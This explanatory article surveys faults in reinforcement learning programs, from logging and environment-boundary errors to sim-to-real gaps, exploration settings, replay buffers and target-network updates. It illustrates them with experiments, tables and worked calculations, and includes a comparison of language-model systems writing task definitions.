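| CleanRL with Gymnasium 1.3 | The program logged no episodes |
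| RLlib 2.53 | The log gave one agent's return instead of the total for several agents |
| PlugRL's own specification | The log showed a return of 0 for a program that followed the specification |

The first five faults could change what an agent learned. All five occurred in software for training several agents, where agents may take turns or leave early and the rules for rewards and endings are more complicated. The last four affected only the log.

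Gou and Lu demonstrated the Gymnasium fault with an environment that gives a reward of 1 on the first step, 2 on the second and so on, and ends after five steps, so every episode has a return of 15. They ran three episodes in each of two copies. Gymnasium logged the first episode of each copy correctly but left out the first step of the other four, reporting a return of 14 and a length of 4. The fault occurs only in same-step mode, and version 1.4 fixed it. One missing reward hardly matters in an episode of 1,000 steps with similar rewards, but it could distort a comparison between methods if episodes are short or the first reward is large.

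CleanRL's fault came from a version mismatch. The library specifies Gymnasium 0.29, and its logging code did not work with changes in later versions.

### Testing whether learning curves reveal faults

Before this study, Gou and Lu took a policy's continued learning as evidence that environments on another machine were working correctly. To test this, they deliberately inserted faults into working programs, a method called mutation testing. They define a boundary fault as any difference between what either the environment or the training code sends and what the other receives.

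They trained agents with the PPO implementation from Stable-Baselines3 on four simulated tasks. In Pendulum the agent swings up a pole, in HalfCheetah it runs on two legs, in Hopper it hops on one, and in Pusher it uses a seven-jointed arm to push an object. There were 21 types of boundary fault:

- For observations, actions, rewards and final observations, they replaced values with zeros, with the previous step's values or with those of a neighbouring environment, or rounded them to a less precise format. This makes 16 types.
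- They limited actions to half their range.
- They invented the end of an episode, left out a time limit, or reported a time limit as a termination.
- They skipped a step and filled in a made-up result.

Hopper had two more fault types because its episodes also end when the robot falls. Gou and Lu could omit that termination or report it as a time limit. They also added two faults to the training log.

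Each fault changed one value, 1% of the values it could affect, or all of them. The experiments on Pendulum also used 0.1% and 10%. Every combination ran with three seeds, for a total of 900 runs with boundary faults.

The learning curves were checked in two ways. The first check required the return to improve by a minimum amount during training, such as 500 on Pendulum. The second flagged a run if its final return was more than three standard deviations from the average of ten fault-free runs. Unless every value was wrong, the first check caught at most 10% of faulty runs and the second at most 21%.

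| Task | Runs that the first check caught when every value was wrong | Median change in final return from one wrong value | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 43% | 15 | 11 |
| HalfCheetah | 35% | 85 | 146 |
| Hopper | 48% | 197 | 259 |
| Pusher | 33% | 0.7 | 1.9 |

The last two columns show why small faults are hard to detect. One wrong value changes training slightly, and the final return changes about as much as it would with a new seed. Some large faults also went unnoticed. On Pendulum, neither check detected a run in which the program reported every time limit as a termination.

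A fault can make the logged return look perfect. When Gou and Lu replaced every reward with zero, the logged return was 0, the best possible score on Pendulum and Pusher. The Pendulum policies from these runs actually scored between −1,196 and −1,639. The first check caught these runs because the return never improved, but a developer who looked only at the final score would have thought training had succeeded.

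### How much damage the faults did

Gou and Lu then tested every final policy for 50 episodes in a fresh environment without faults. Of the 728 faulty runs that had passed both curve checks, 723 scored no more than three standard deviations below the fault-free runs. The five exceptions were all on Pendulum, and each had a different combination of fault and dose. Some of these five may have had unlucky seeds, since there were so few fault-free runs for comparison.

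Another 106 runs produced similarly poor policies, and all of them had failed at least one of the two curve checks, so together the checks caught 106 of the 111 clearly damaged policies. They were therefore good at detecting harm, even though they were poor at detecting faults. However, the second check requires ten runs known to be free of faults, which a developer with a new program does not have.

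In 888 of the 900 runs with faults, the network ended up with different weights from the fault-free run with the same seed. Different weights are not damage in themselves, because changing the seed also changes them. The more practical problem is that if a fault alters the logged rewards of only one of two methods being compared, researchers may mistake its effect for a real difference between the methods.

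These results probably understate the danger in harder settings. All four tasks were simulated and gave frequent rewards, so a few wrong values had little influence. With a sparse reward, losing a single value could remove the only sign of success in an episode. An algorithm with a replay buffer could also train on the same false transition many times. Gou and Lu did not test either of these cases, nor did they test images, long tasks or real robots. Whether a fault is noticed also depends on the test. The time-limit fault went unnoticed on Pendulum, but Pardo and colleagues found large differences when they let Hopper run far beyond the limit used in training.

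### Keeping a record on both sides

The most reliable check that Gou and Lu tried was a step ledger. A small program around each environment records the observation it gave, the action it received and everything it returned. Another program records what the training code sent and received. Comparing the two records step by step shows where they first differ.

A boundary fault is by definition a difference between the two sides, so a complete ledger must show it. In the experiment, the ledger caught all 585 faulty runs on Pendulum, Hopper and Pusher and identified the step and value where each fault began. It raised no false alarms in 81 runs without a boundary fault. Gou and Lu did not use it on HalfCheetah. The ledger added a median of 3% to the training time on Pendulum, and its records took up about 150 megabytes per run on Hopper.

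The ledger also caught all 21 types of fault from a single wrong value when the environment ran on a laptop and the training code on a workstation. Comparing the final weights with those of a fault-free run is not possible with this setup, because two machines can produce slightly different results from the same seed. Even on one machine, comparing weights missed 12 faulty Hopper runs. In each, the fault had changed the final observation of an episode that ended in a fall, and Stable-Baselines3 reads the final observation only when an episode ends at a time limit.

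A simpler option is to count episodes, steps and rewards next to the environment and compare the totals with the training log. This caught the two log faults and most faults in rewards and episode endings. It missed faults in observations and actions, and time limits that the program reported as terminations, because these don't change the totals.

Where the record is kept also affects which faults it catches. When Gou and Lu kept it on the training side, it caught only the log faults, because the values were already wrong when they arrived. The same problem occurs with a robot that developers can reach only through its own control software, because the record can start no closer to the robot than that software. If a simulator calculates a movement incorrectly, both halves of the record contain the same wrong movement.

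## When the training problem differs from the real task

Matching records on both sides of the interface prove only that the data arrived unchanged. The developer may still have left the robot's speed out of the observations, or trained the robot in a simulator with the wrong friction. The agent then learns to solve a different problem from the one the developer cares about.

### Observations that leave something out

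Thomas and colleagues include a fault type for states that omit crucial information. Such states break the Markov property, the assumption that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

Suppose a CartPole agent observes the cart's position and the pole's angle, but no velocities, and the pole is exactly upright. If the pole is swinging right at 0.5 radians per second, it will lean right by about 0.05 radians a tenth of a second later, so the cart should move right to stay under it, and likewise left if the pole is swinging left. The observation is the same in both cases, so a policy that uses only the current observation has to treat them alike, however long it trains. The developer can add the velocities to the observation or supply several recent observations, from which the network can estimate the velocities. In their Atari experiments, Mnih and colleagues gave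 the network the last four frames.

Some omissions from the agent's observations are harder to spot. If the reward penalises sudden changes of action, the agent needs to know its previous action, because the reward depends on it. If a motor carries out each command three steps late, the agent also needs to know which commands it has sent that the motor has not yet executed, because the next movement depends on them.

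### Badly scaled observations and actions

Inputs on very different scales can slow learning even when no input is missing. For example, a drone might observe an altitude of 500 metres and a tilt of 0.1 radians. In the network's first layer, the gradient for each weight is proportional to its input, so plain gradient descent makes updates to the altitude weights 5,000 times as large as those to the tilt weights. A learning rate low enough for the altitude weights therefore barely changes how the network responds to tilt.

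The usual remedy is to subtract each input's average and divide by its standard deviation. Thomas and colleagues cite a study of about 250,000 trained agents, which found this critical for high performance in almost every environment tested. The program also has to save the averages and standard deviations and reuse them after training, or the network will receive different numbers for the same altitude.

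Actions need a suitable scale too. Many policies for continuous control initially sample actions from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The cart in Xu and Tran's *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) has a motor that accepts −10 to 10 volts. Without rescaling, about 95% of the samples would lie between −2 and 2 volts, so the agent would hardly ever try a strong push. If the motor accepted only −0.1 to 0.1 volts, about 92% of the samples would fall outside the range. The program would clip these to the nearest limit, so the agent would mostly switch between full power in one direction and full power in the other.

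### Action encoding, frame skip and starting states

Suppose an agent controls ten valves, each either open or closed. If a developer treats each of the 1,024 combinations as a separate action, what the agent learns about opening valve 3 in one combination does not carry over directly to the other 511 that also open it. If the agent instead has one open-or-closed output for each valve, it can learn about each valve across all combinations.

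Frame skip is the number of frames for which the program repeats each action. At 60 frames per second, a skip of 4 lets the agent make 15 decisions per second, and a skip of 30 lets it make two, which may be too slow to dodge. With no skip, each action makes little difference and every reward is more steps away. The skip can also hide information. Mnih and colleagues used a skip of 4 for most Atari games but 3 for Space Invaders, where the lasers blink at a rate that made them invisible with a skip of 4.

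A start state that never varies lets the agent succeed by memorising. For example, an agent that always starts a car race at the same point on the same track can learn a fixed sequence of steering movements. It will fail if it starts a metre to the left, but a test from the usual starting point will not reveal this. When Xu and Tran trained a policy to balance a pole on a cart, they drew the cart's starting position, the pole's starting angle and both starting velocities at random from a small range.

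### Task definitions that run but do not work

A program with any of these faults can run without raising an error. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when language models write the whole task definition. Each system received a written description of a simulated robot task and had to define the observations, actions, reward and end conditions, then write the code to train a policy. CartPole was the easiest of the five tasks. In two others, a four-legged robot (Ant) and a humanoid had to move forward. In the remaining two, a robot arm had to reach a target or lift an object.

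The researchers' own system, ARPG, divides the work among several language-model agents. They settle the task's parameters, objective, variables and constraints in a fixed order before defining the state, action and reward. If an agent reports low confidence in its result, another agent checks it against a list. The study compared ARPG with the coding agents Codex and Claude Code, and with GPT-5.2 revising its own code after error messages. There were three measures:

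- Modelling success means that the task definition is sound. One researcher judged this without knowing which system had written it, and a definition also passed if its trained policy succeeded.
- Environment success means that the code ran without errors.
- Policy success means that the trained policy met the task's criteria in at least 16 of 20 test episodes.

Each system attempted each task ten times. The table adds up the results for the four harder tasks, which makes 40 attempts per system.

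| System | Sound definition | Code ran | Policy succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARPG | 38 | 34 | 26 |
| Codex | 9 | 22 | 7 |
| Claude Code | 5 | 37 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 with revisions | 3 | 21 | 1 |

Claude Code's programs ran in 37 of 40 attempts but produced a successful policy in only three. ARPG did better mainly because of its definitions. When Je-Gal and colleagues ran ARPG's agents in parallel instead of in sequence, 19 of 20 environments for the two robot-arm tasks still ran, but none produced a successful policy.

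One of the failed definitions for Ant, written by Codex, shows how this can happen. The task was to run in a fixed direction, the x-axis of the simulated world. The observation gave velocity relative to the robot's body, while the reward used velocity along the x-axis, and the definition did not say how to convert one into the other. If the robot runs at 1 metre per second in the direction it is facing, its forward velocity relative to its body is always 1. Its velocity along the x-axis depends on its heading:

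| Angle between heading and x-axis | Forward velocity relative to body | Velocity along x-axis |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 60° | 1 | 0.5 |
| 90° | 1 | 0 |
| 180° | 1 | −1 |

If the observation does not include the heading, the same observation can come with any of these rewards, so the agent cannot tell whether it is running the right way. If the code mistakenly uses the body's velocity in the reward, running in any direction earns full reward. Neither mistake raises an error, because both velocities are valid arrays of three numbers.

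Some other failed definitions gave no reward for lifting an object until the program judged that the robot had grasped it. Others ended the episode when any part of a humanoid other than its feet pressed on something with more than 10 newtons of force, so the humanoid could never practise recovering from a stumble. Je-Gal and colleagues found these cases by reading the definitions. They didn't correct one mistake at a time and retrain, so they couldn't measure how much each mistake contributed to the failures.

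The modelling scores are also less reliable than the policy scores. They depend on one person's judgement and on some strict rules, such as a time limit of between 16 and 20 seconds for Ant. With ten attempts per task, four successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 17% to 69%. Claude Code ran on a different language model (Sonnet 4.6) from the other systems in the table, so Codex is the fairer comparison for ARPG, and newer models may do better than either. But the gap between code that runs and policies that work is too large to be due to chance.

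Of the ten sound definitions ARPG wrote for the lifting task, nine ran, but only four led to a successful policy. Je-Gal and colleagues attribute such failures mostly to numerical details, including badly balanced reward weights and inconsistent coordinates. In a separate set of humanoid runs, the checking agent fixed 130 of 204 violations of its checklist but introduced 30 new ones.

### Where simulators differ from reality

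Even when a task is well defined, its simulation may be poor. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) sorts the differences between a simulator and a real robot into four groups.

| Source | What simulators often simplify or omit | Possible symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Parts that bend, varying friction, falling battery voltage | The robot overshoots or drops an object |
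| Sensing | Lens distortion, noise that changes with light or motion | The robot fails to recognise objects |
| Actuation | Motors that respond late or ignore small commands | Movements are jerky or unstable |
| System design | Lost messages, safety limits, different control rates | The robot freezes or reacts wrongly to a safety stop |

Small delays in observation can matter a lot. If a robot's hand moves at 1 metre per second and the policy's observations are 50 milliseconds old, the hand is 5 centimetres from its last observed position.

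No simulator is perfect, so a difference from reality is not a fault in itself. It causes trouble if the policy relies on the part that is wrong. Aljalbout and colleagues therefore distinguish the reality gap, which is the difference between the two environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference in one policy's expected return:

G = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

A policy that fails completely in both places has a gap of zero, so the measure is useful only alongside the return itself. Many robot studies compare success rates instead. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) tested general robot policies in matched simulated and real episodes, and every policy succeeded more often in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. The simulator was still useful for choosing between policies, because comparisons between them also held on the real robot.

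A simulator can also underestimate success rates on the real robot while still ranking policies correctly. *DREAM* (2026) compared three policies on two tasks and found success rates mostly 7 to 14 percentage points lower in simulation than on the robot, with the policies in the same order.

### Policies that exploit the simulator

Reinforcement learning adds a particular risk because the agent searches for whatever works in the simulator. In *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026) started with policies that had learned eight tasks from human demonstrations on a real robot hand, then tried to improve the policies with reinforcement learning in simulation.

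| Method | Average success in simulation | Average success on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 1.8% | 37.8% |
| Unrestricted reinforcement learning (FPO) | 61.8% | 17.8% |
| Small corrections to the original actions | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| SCORE, the researchers' method | 76.2% | 89.9% |

Unrestricted training made the policies far better in simulation and worse on the robot. In a task that required pushing a ball into a goal, the hand learned to exploit a quirk of the simulated contact by hitting the table hard and trapping the ball. This worked in 91% of simulated attempts and 20% of real ones. In another task, the hand was supposed to screw in a light bulb but pulled the stand off the table. Yu and colleagues call this reward hacking, but the loophole was in the simulated physics. The main reward was the same success condition that they used on the robot.

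SCORE leaves the original policy unchanged. That policy turns an observation and some random numbers into an action. Reinforcement learning chooses those numbers and adds a small correction to the action. The agent can therefore favour the best of the demonstrated behaviours, but it can't stray far from them or learn a behaviour that the demonstrations lack. For example, a policy that had learned to grasp cups could not learn to pinch a carrot this way.

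The two columns in the table are not directly comparable, because the simulated tests usually varied the starting positions and physical properties more. This helps explain why the original policy and SCORE did better on the robot than in simulation. The real tests also had only 8 to 24 attempts per task. Neither point explains why unrestricted training did worse than the original policy on the robot, since both faced the same real tests.

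Xu and Tran had a similar problem with their cart. Their policy for balancing the pole transferred from simulation without trouble. A second policy, for swinging the pole up from below, worked in simulation but broke the real cart's plastic wheels in about two seconds. It had switched the motor between nearly −10 and 10 volts in less than 0.05 seconds. The reward included a small penalty for high voltage but none for changing it quickly, and the simulated wheels could not break. Xu and Tran added a filter that smoothed the voltage and varied the simulator's parameters by gradually increasing amounts. The new policy swung the pole high enough for the balancing policy to take over in all their experiments.

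Tests in simulation can also make an essential component look unimportant. *SimRetract* (2026) used simulated demonstrations to train a robot to take a surgical retractor, a tool that holds tissue aside, from a surgeon's hand. Removing the mask that marks the instrument in the robot's input lowered the grasp success rate from 94% to 88% in simulation, but from 90% to 22% on the real robot. A developer who tested only in simulation might have dropped the mask to simplify the program.

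### What randomising the simulator does and costs

Developers often don't know the real robot's exact mass or friction. With domain randomisation, they vary such properties during training so that the policy does not depend on one set of values. *GzDRL* (2026) trained two policies to balance a pole on a simulated drone, one with fixed properties and the other with masses, inertias and motor response times that varied by up to 10%. The second policy scored slightly lower during training (398 against 428) but much higher in 1,000 test episodes with varied properties (643 against 440). These tests also took place in simulation, so they show robustness to the kind of variation used in training but don't show that the policy would work on a real drone.

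The drawback is that one policy has to suit many different robots, and it may become too cautious for any of them. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three ranges of variation for a walking humanoid. The average error in forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with the narrow range, 0.20 with the middle one and 0.27 with the wide one. Too much variation can also make training diverge, according to *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which widened the range gradually for this reason.

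Measuring the real system can work better than randomising. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026) used a second simulator in place of a real pendulum. The pendulum had a mass of 2.0 and a length of 1.5 in this simulator, while both were 1.0 in the training simulator. Returns in this task are negative, and higher is better.

| Training method | Average return on the target pendulum |
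|---|---|
| Assumed values, no variation | −771 |
| Wide range that includes the true values | −749 |
| Values estimated from 10 test runs, no variation | −344 |

Adding a wide band of variation around the estimated values lowered the return by 165 to 198. However, the pendulum differed from the training simulator in only two numbers, and the program could estimate both. Rizvi and Tomar expect randomisation to be more useful on real robots, which also have effects that the simulator does not model, such as slack in the gears. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends combining the methods for tasks that need precision, by measuring the important properties first and then varying them within the remaining uncertainty.

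Randomisation does not guarantee safety either. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs a task with a safety limit in which every simulator is arbitrarily close to the real environment, yet a policy trained across all of them exceeds the limit in reality.

### Changes between training and use

A policy can also fail because the program around it changes after training. Aljalbout and colleagues cite a different control rate, a missing filter and a safety check that the simulator lacked. The program may also pick actions differently. Thomas and colleagues list two such faults: forcing a policy that learned to act randomly to act deterministically, and the reverse.

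To see how the first can do harm, imagine a row of five cells, A to E, with the goal in C. The agent cannot tell B and D apart, but it recognises the end cells and always moves inwards from them. If it goes left or right with equal probability in B and D, it reaches the goal from either cell in three moves on average. If the developer makes it deterministic and it always goes right, it reaches the goal from B in one move, but from D it moves back and forth between E and D forever. The randomness made up for missing information, and an observation that distinguished B from D would remove the need for it.

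The reverse fault often means that exploration is still on after training. A DQN agent that still takes a random action 5% of the time has a 92% chance of taking at least one in a 50-step episode. This may not matter in a game where the agent can recover from mistakes, but for a robot walking along a ledge, one wrong step can ruin the episode.

Switching from random actions in training to deterministic ones afterwards can be harmless. Xu and Tran trained their balancing policy to sample each voltage from a normal distribution but used only the mean on the real cart. The policy recovered when they tapped the pole up to about 14 degrees from upright. *Diffusion Actor-Critic* (2024) describes training a random policy and testing a deterministic one as common practice. Its own method samples ten actions and takes the one with the highest estimated value, because this performed better. The switch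 is a fault only if it makes the agent worse at the task, which a developer can check by testing the same policy both ways.

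## Faults in exploration, replay and network updates

A DQN agent that takes no random actions during training may never learn a good policy, although random actions can make a finished policy perform worse. Nikanjam and colleagues applied the label "missing exploration" to a CartPole program from a December 2017 Stack Overflow question (47750291). Bouchoucha and colleagues, who reproduced the program, give the question's title as "Deep Q score stuck at 9 for CartPole". CartPole pays 1 for every step until the pole leans too far or the cart runs off the track, so a score of 9 means that the pole fell almost at once. TensorFlow (2018) measured an average score of about 20 for an agent that acts at random, so this agent performed worse after training than a random one.

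### An agent that never explores

The program always took the action that its Q-network rated highest. Suppose the untrained network rates pushing left slightly above pushing right. The agent pushes left until the pole falls, nine steps later. Each step earns a reward of 1, so training raises the starting value of pushing left towards 8.6, the discounted sum of nine rewards when γ is 0.99. The data contain no pushes to the right, so training can't correct the value of pushing right.

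In a real network the two outputs share most of their weights, so training on one action also shifts the value of the other. Nikanjam and colleagues consider explicit random actions more effective for exploration than the network's own variability, which they say some developers rely on.

A score this low can have other causes. The blog adgefficiency describes a CartPole agent whose score fell to about 10 after exploration ended. The developer inferred that the network was picking the same action every time, and suspected that its weights never changed.

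The accepted answer to question 47750291 made the program take a random action with this probability:

ε = 2^(−episode/30)

The probability of a random action starts at 1 and falls to 0.5 at episode 30, 0.03 at episode 150 and 0.001 at episode 300. Missing exploration is clearly specific to reinforcement learning, because a network that trains on a fixed dataset gets the same examples whatever it predicts.

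### Exploration that fades too fast or too slowly

The 30 in the formula is a half-life, so the probability of a random action halves every 30 episodes. The table shows the effect of other values. Its last column adds up the random actions over the first 300 episodes, assuming that all episodes are equally long.

| Half-life in episodes | ε at episode 30 | ε at episode 150 | ε at episode 300 | Total, in fully random episodes |
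|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.001 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 5 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 44 |
| 300 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 217 |

With a half-life of 3 episodes, the agent takes only about 100 random actions in total if a random episode lasts 20 steps. After that, it relies on what the network learned from those actions. With a half-life of 300 episodes, half of its actions are still random at episode 300, so the score stays low even if the network has already learned the task. Testing the agent without random actions shows which problem it has.

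One of the programs Bouchoucha and colleagues collected, a DQN agent for the Atari game Pong, stopped exploring too early. It also lacked activation functions in two layers, an ordinary neural-network fault. Either mistake could explain poor play, so a developer who fixed only one might wrongly conclude that it was not a fault.

The formula in the accepted answer sets no minimum exploration rate. By episode 600 the agent chooses only about one action in a million at random, so if it has settled on a mediocre policy by then, it will hardly ever try anything else. Thomas and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the rate above zero for the rest of training, but low enough not to interfere with learning.

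They also tested the minimum exploration rate separately. They sampled up to five altered values, trained ten agents with each, and compared every agent with one that had the original value and the same seed. After excluding pairs in which the original agent was weaker, they counted a value as harmful if at least half of the agents failed significantly more often than their counterparts. On CartPole, 60% of the altered values were harmful, and on LunarLander, a task in which the agent lands a spacecraft, 80% were. These percentages are rough because so few values were tested.

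Even with a reasonable exploration rate, random actions sometimes fail to explore enough of the environment. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill, and each swing requires many pushes in the same direction. An agent that picks among the three actions at random has about a one in 3.5 billion chance of pushing right 20 times in a row. The car therefore mostly jitters near the bottom of the valley, and making the exploration rate decay more slowly only prolongs this.

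### The entropy coefficient

PPO samples each action from the policy's own probabilities, so it explores without a separate ε. However, those probabilities can collapse onto one action before the agent has properly tried the others. Many programs therefore add a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices:

H = −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s)

With two actions, the policy's entropy H is 0.69 if it picks each half the time and 0.06 if it picks one 99% of the time. The entropy coefficient β sets the weight of the entropy bonus.

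Suppose one action always earns 1 and the other always earns 0. If p is the probability of the better action, training maximises p + βH, and the best value is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1/β))

When β is 0.01, p is almost 1, but when β is 1, p is 0.73, so the agent keeps choosing the worse action 27% of the time however long it trains. If the better action earned 10 instead, p would be almost 1 even with β at 1. A coefficient that suits one reward scale can therefore be wrong for another, unless the program normalises its advantage estimates.

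When Thomas and colleagues changed the entropy coefficient for PPO, none of the values they tried was harmful on CartPole, but all of them were harmful on LunarLander. A developer who tests an entropy setting only on CartPole could easily miss the fault.

### What the replay buffer keeps

A program without a replay buffer trains on consecutive steps. In CartPole these are 0.02 seconds apart, so 32 steps cover about 0.6 seconds, and the pole may lean the same way the whole time. The network adjusts to that situation at the expense of others, then does the same for the next one. Bouchoucha and colleagues attribute the noisy learning in one CartPole program to a missing buffer. Unshuffled data can cause similar trouble in ordinary deep learning.

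The size of the replay buffer limits how old the training data can be. Suppose a program adds one transition per step and trains on a batch of 32 every four steps. In a buffer of N transitions, each transition stays for N steps. The program makes N/4 updates in that time, and each update picks the transition with probability 32/N, so the program uses each transition eight times on average, whatever the value of N. A larger buffer spreads those eight uses over a longer period, so more of the training data come from policies the agent no longer uses.

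A small replay buffer may hold no examples of rare situations. If the pole comes close to falling once every 5,000 steps, a buffer of 1,000 transitions will usually contain no near-falls, while a buffer of 100,000 will contain about 20. An agent with the small buffer may become good at balancing, stop seeing near-falls and lose the ability to recover from them. Its score then collapses after a long period of success. Thomas and colleagues describe the same kind of forgetting in agents that learn several tasks or levels, where the buffer holds too few examples of some of them.

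Large buffers also have drawbacks, but Pardo and colleagues found that faulty time limits caused some of the slow learning that earlier researchers had blamed on buffer size. A developer should therefore check the end-of-episode signals before changing the buffer size.

Training can also fail because of what is stored in the replay buffer. One developer asked about a loss that grew exponentially and, in the question's title, blamed *detach()*, a function that stops gradients. Bouchoucha and colleagues list the fault as a failure to store the end of the episode. CartPole gives a reward of 1 per step, so without final transitions every target is 1 plus a discounted future value. With γ at 0.99, the only value consistent with these targets is 100, even if the pole always falls after nine steps.

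Thomas and colleagues also varied how many steps the agent takes before training begins. An agent that starts training too early trains repeatedly on a few transitions, while one that starts too late uses up the training budget. With DQN, 60% of the altered values were harmful on CartPole and 80% on LunarLander.

The number of updates per step can also be wrong, even when it is copied from a closely related algorithm. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) trained two Q-functions, each of which helped compute the other's targets. On 11 Atari games, doubling the update rate from one every eight steps to one every four lowered performance. They suggest that more frequent updates reuse each transition more often and change the policy faster, which makes the data less stable. But Double DQN, a standard algorithm that trains one Q-function, did not benefit from the lower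 rate.

In another test, Nagarajan and colleagues split the buffer in half, one half for each Q-function. This reduced overestimation, but performance fell slightly when the Q-functions shared most of their network and substantially when they were separate networks. Lower overestimation alone therefore does not show that a change to the buffer has helped.

### Why DQN needs a delayed copy

The target network exists because an update that increases Q(s, a) often increases the values of the next state too. This raises the target for Q(s, a) and can make learning diverge, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains.

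A network with a single weight w shows how quickly this can happen. Let the value of a state be w and the value of the next state be 2w, with no reward. If γ is 0.99, the target is 1.98w. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update gives:

w ← w + 0.1 × (1.98w − w) = 1.098w

The true value is 0, but after 100 updates w has grown about 11,500-fold. If a target network holds the target at 1.98 times the original weight for those 100 updates, w levels off at that value. This delay only slows the growth, because w can nearly double again after each new copy. In a full task, training on other transitions may correct the error in the meantime.

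Lee (2026), in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, proves when such a delay is enough for learning to converge. The proof covers networks that calculate a value as a weighted sum of fixed features, not deep networks. If learning would converge when the problem is solved fully for each frozen target, it also converges for all sufficiently long copying intervals, provided the learning rate is within a certain range. Intermediate intervals have no such general guarantee. In the one-weight example, solving fully for each target multiplies w by 1.98 every time, so no copying interval would make it converge.

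This fault is specific to reinforcement learning in the sense that the targets come from the learner's own value estimates.

### Updating the target network too often or too rarely

In *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026) studied the copying interval in a 4-by-4 grid. They stored the values in a table instead of a neural network and repeated each experiment with 50 seeds.

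| Updates between copies | Result with γ = 0.9 | Result with γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Levelled off at a fairly large error | Failed |
| 10,000 | Levelled off at a fairly large error | Levelled off at a large error |
| 100,000 | Reached a small error | Reached a small error |

The short intervals failed because the rewards were noisy. Some cells gave a reward of either 2.0 or −2.1 with equal probability, an average of −0.05, while ordinary cells averaged −0.015. The task has 52 combinations of state and action, so 1,000 updates provide about 19 samples of each. The typical error in an average of 19 such rewards is about 0.47, far more than the difference between the two kinds of cell. With 100,000 updates it is about 0.05. If the program copies the values too early, it uses inaccurate values to compute the next targets, and by taking the maximum over actions it favours values that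 are too high.

Weissmann and colleagues saw a similar pattern with DQN on LunarLander. Short intervals sometimes failed, medium ones learned quickly and then levelled off, and long ones learned slowly but succeeded. They recommend lengthening the interval during training, since rough values are good enough at the start. They replaced DQN's usual optimiser with a simpler one to match their theory, so their intervals may not suit standard programs.

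Long intervals between copies to the target network delay the spread of information about rewards. Suppose all values start at zero and the only reward lies 50 steps ahead. At first, only the last step's target includes the reward, and each copy extends it one step further back. With 10,000 updates between copies, the reward could take about 500,000 updates to affect the first step, although a neural network may generalise and shorten this.

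On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a tenfold longer interval between target network updates lowered DQN's average score over training by 23%, from 0.292 to 0.226. A version that accounted for the target network's age when selecting training transitions lost about 2%. Two of the CartPole programs that Bouchoucha and colleagues collected also updated the target network too rarely, and one of their developers had asked why the loss was increasing. A growing loss can therefore result from updating the target network too rarely as well as too often.

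If the program never updates the target network, the future part of every target comes from the network's initial random values. The agent then learns little beyond the immediate reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes periodic copying as a compromise between a constantly moving target and one that never changes.

The interval can also change by accident. Developers often count it in environment steps, but Nagarajan and colleagues argue that the number of network updates is what matters. An interval of 30,000 steps contains 7,500 updates if the program trains every four steps. If a developer then switches to training every eight steps, the same interval contains only 3,750.

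### Soft updates and accidental sharing

Many algorithms move the target network slightly after every update instead of copying it periodically:

θ⁻ ← (1 − τ)θ⁻ + τθ

θ stands for the weights of the current network and θ⁻ for those of the target network. With τ at 0.005, the share of the old target weights after n updates is 0.995ⁿ, which falls to half after about 138 updates. With τ at 0.05 this takes about 14 updates, and with τ at 1 there is no delay.

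Some programs define the coefficient as the share of old weights to keep, so they use 0.995 where others use 0.005. If a developer copies 0.995 into the formula above, the target network becomes almost identical to the current network after one update. The program still runs, but the target network no longer does anything useful.

Thomas and colleagues altered τ for two actor-critic algorithms, which train a policy and a value function together. With soft actor-critic (SAC), 80% of the altered values were harmful on a parking task and 50% on a simulated humanoid. With the related algorithm TQC, the shares were 40% on the parking task and 0% on the humanoid.

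Their taxonomy also includes target networks that are not independent of the current network. In Python, for example, `target = network` gives the same object a second name instead of copying it. Every update to the current network then also changes the target network, even if the program is meant to wait 10,000 steps before copying the weights.

Double DQN adds another way to mix up the current and target networks. It uses the current network to choose the best next action and the target network to estimate that action's value. This reduces the overestimation that comes from using one network for both steps. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the network's estimate for each is independently 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability. The higher of the two estimates averages 0.5. If a second network with independent errors of the same kind evaluates the chosen action, the average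 is 0.

A developer who uses the target network both to choose the next action and to estimate its value has unknowingly written ordinary DQN instead of Double DQN. Even a correct Double DQN program gets only part of the benefit, because the target network is an older copy of the current one and shares many of its errors. Nagarajan and colleagues found that Double DQN overestimated values in nearly all of 57 Atari games. Their method reduced overestimation in 42 of the games and performed better in 47.

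### When a missing target network is not a fault

Whether a missing target network or replay buffer is a fault depends on the algorithm. PQN, a recent method that learns Q-values, has neither (*On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

The effect of removing target networks can depend on the task. *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization* (2025) removed them from one algorithm. Performance did not change significantly on MyoSuite, a set of tasks with simulated muscles, but dropped significantly on other tasks.

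*Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removed the delayed copy of the encoder, the part of the network that turns observations into features.

| Simulated robot | Score with the delayed encoder | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 10,223 | 305 |
| Ant | 6,901 | 3,970 |
| Walker2d | 6,039 | 5,944 |
| HalfCheetah | 12,939 | 12,838 |
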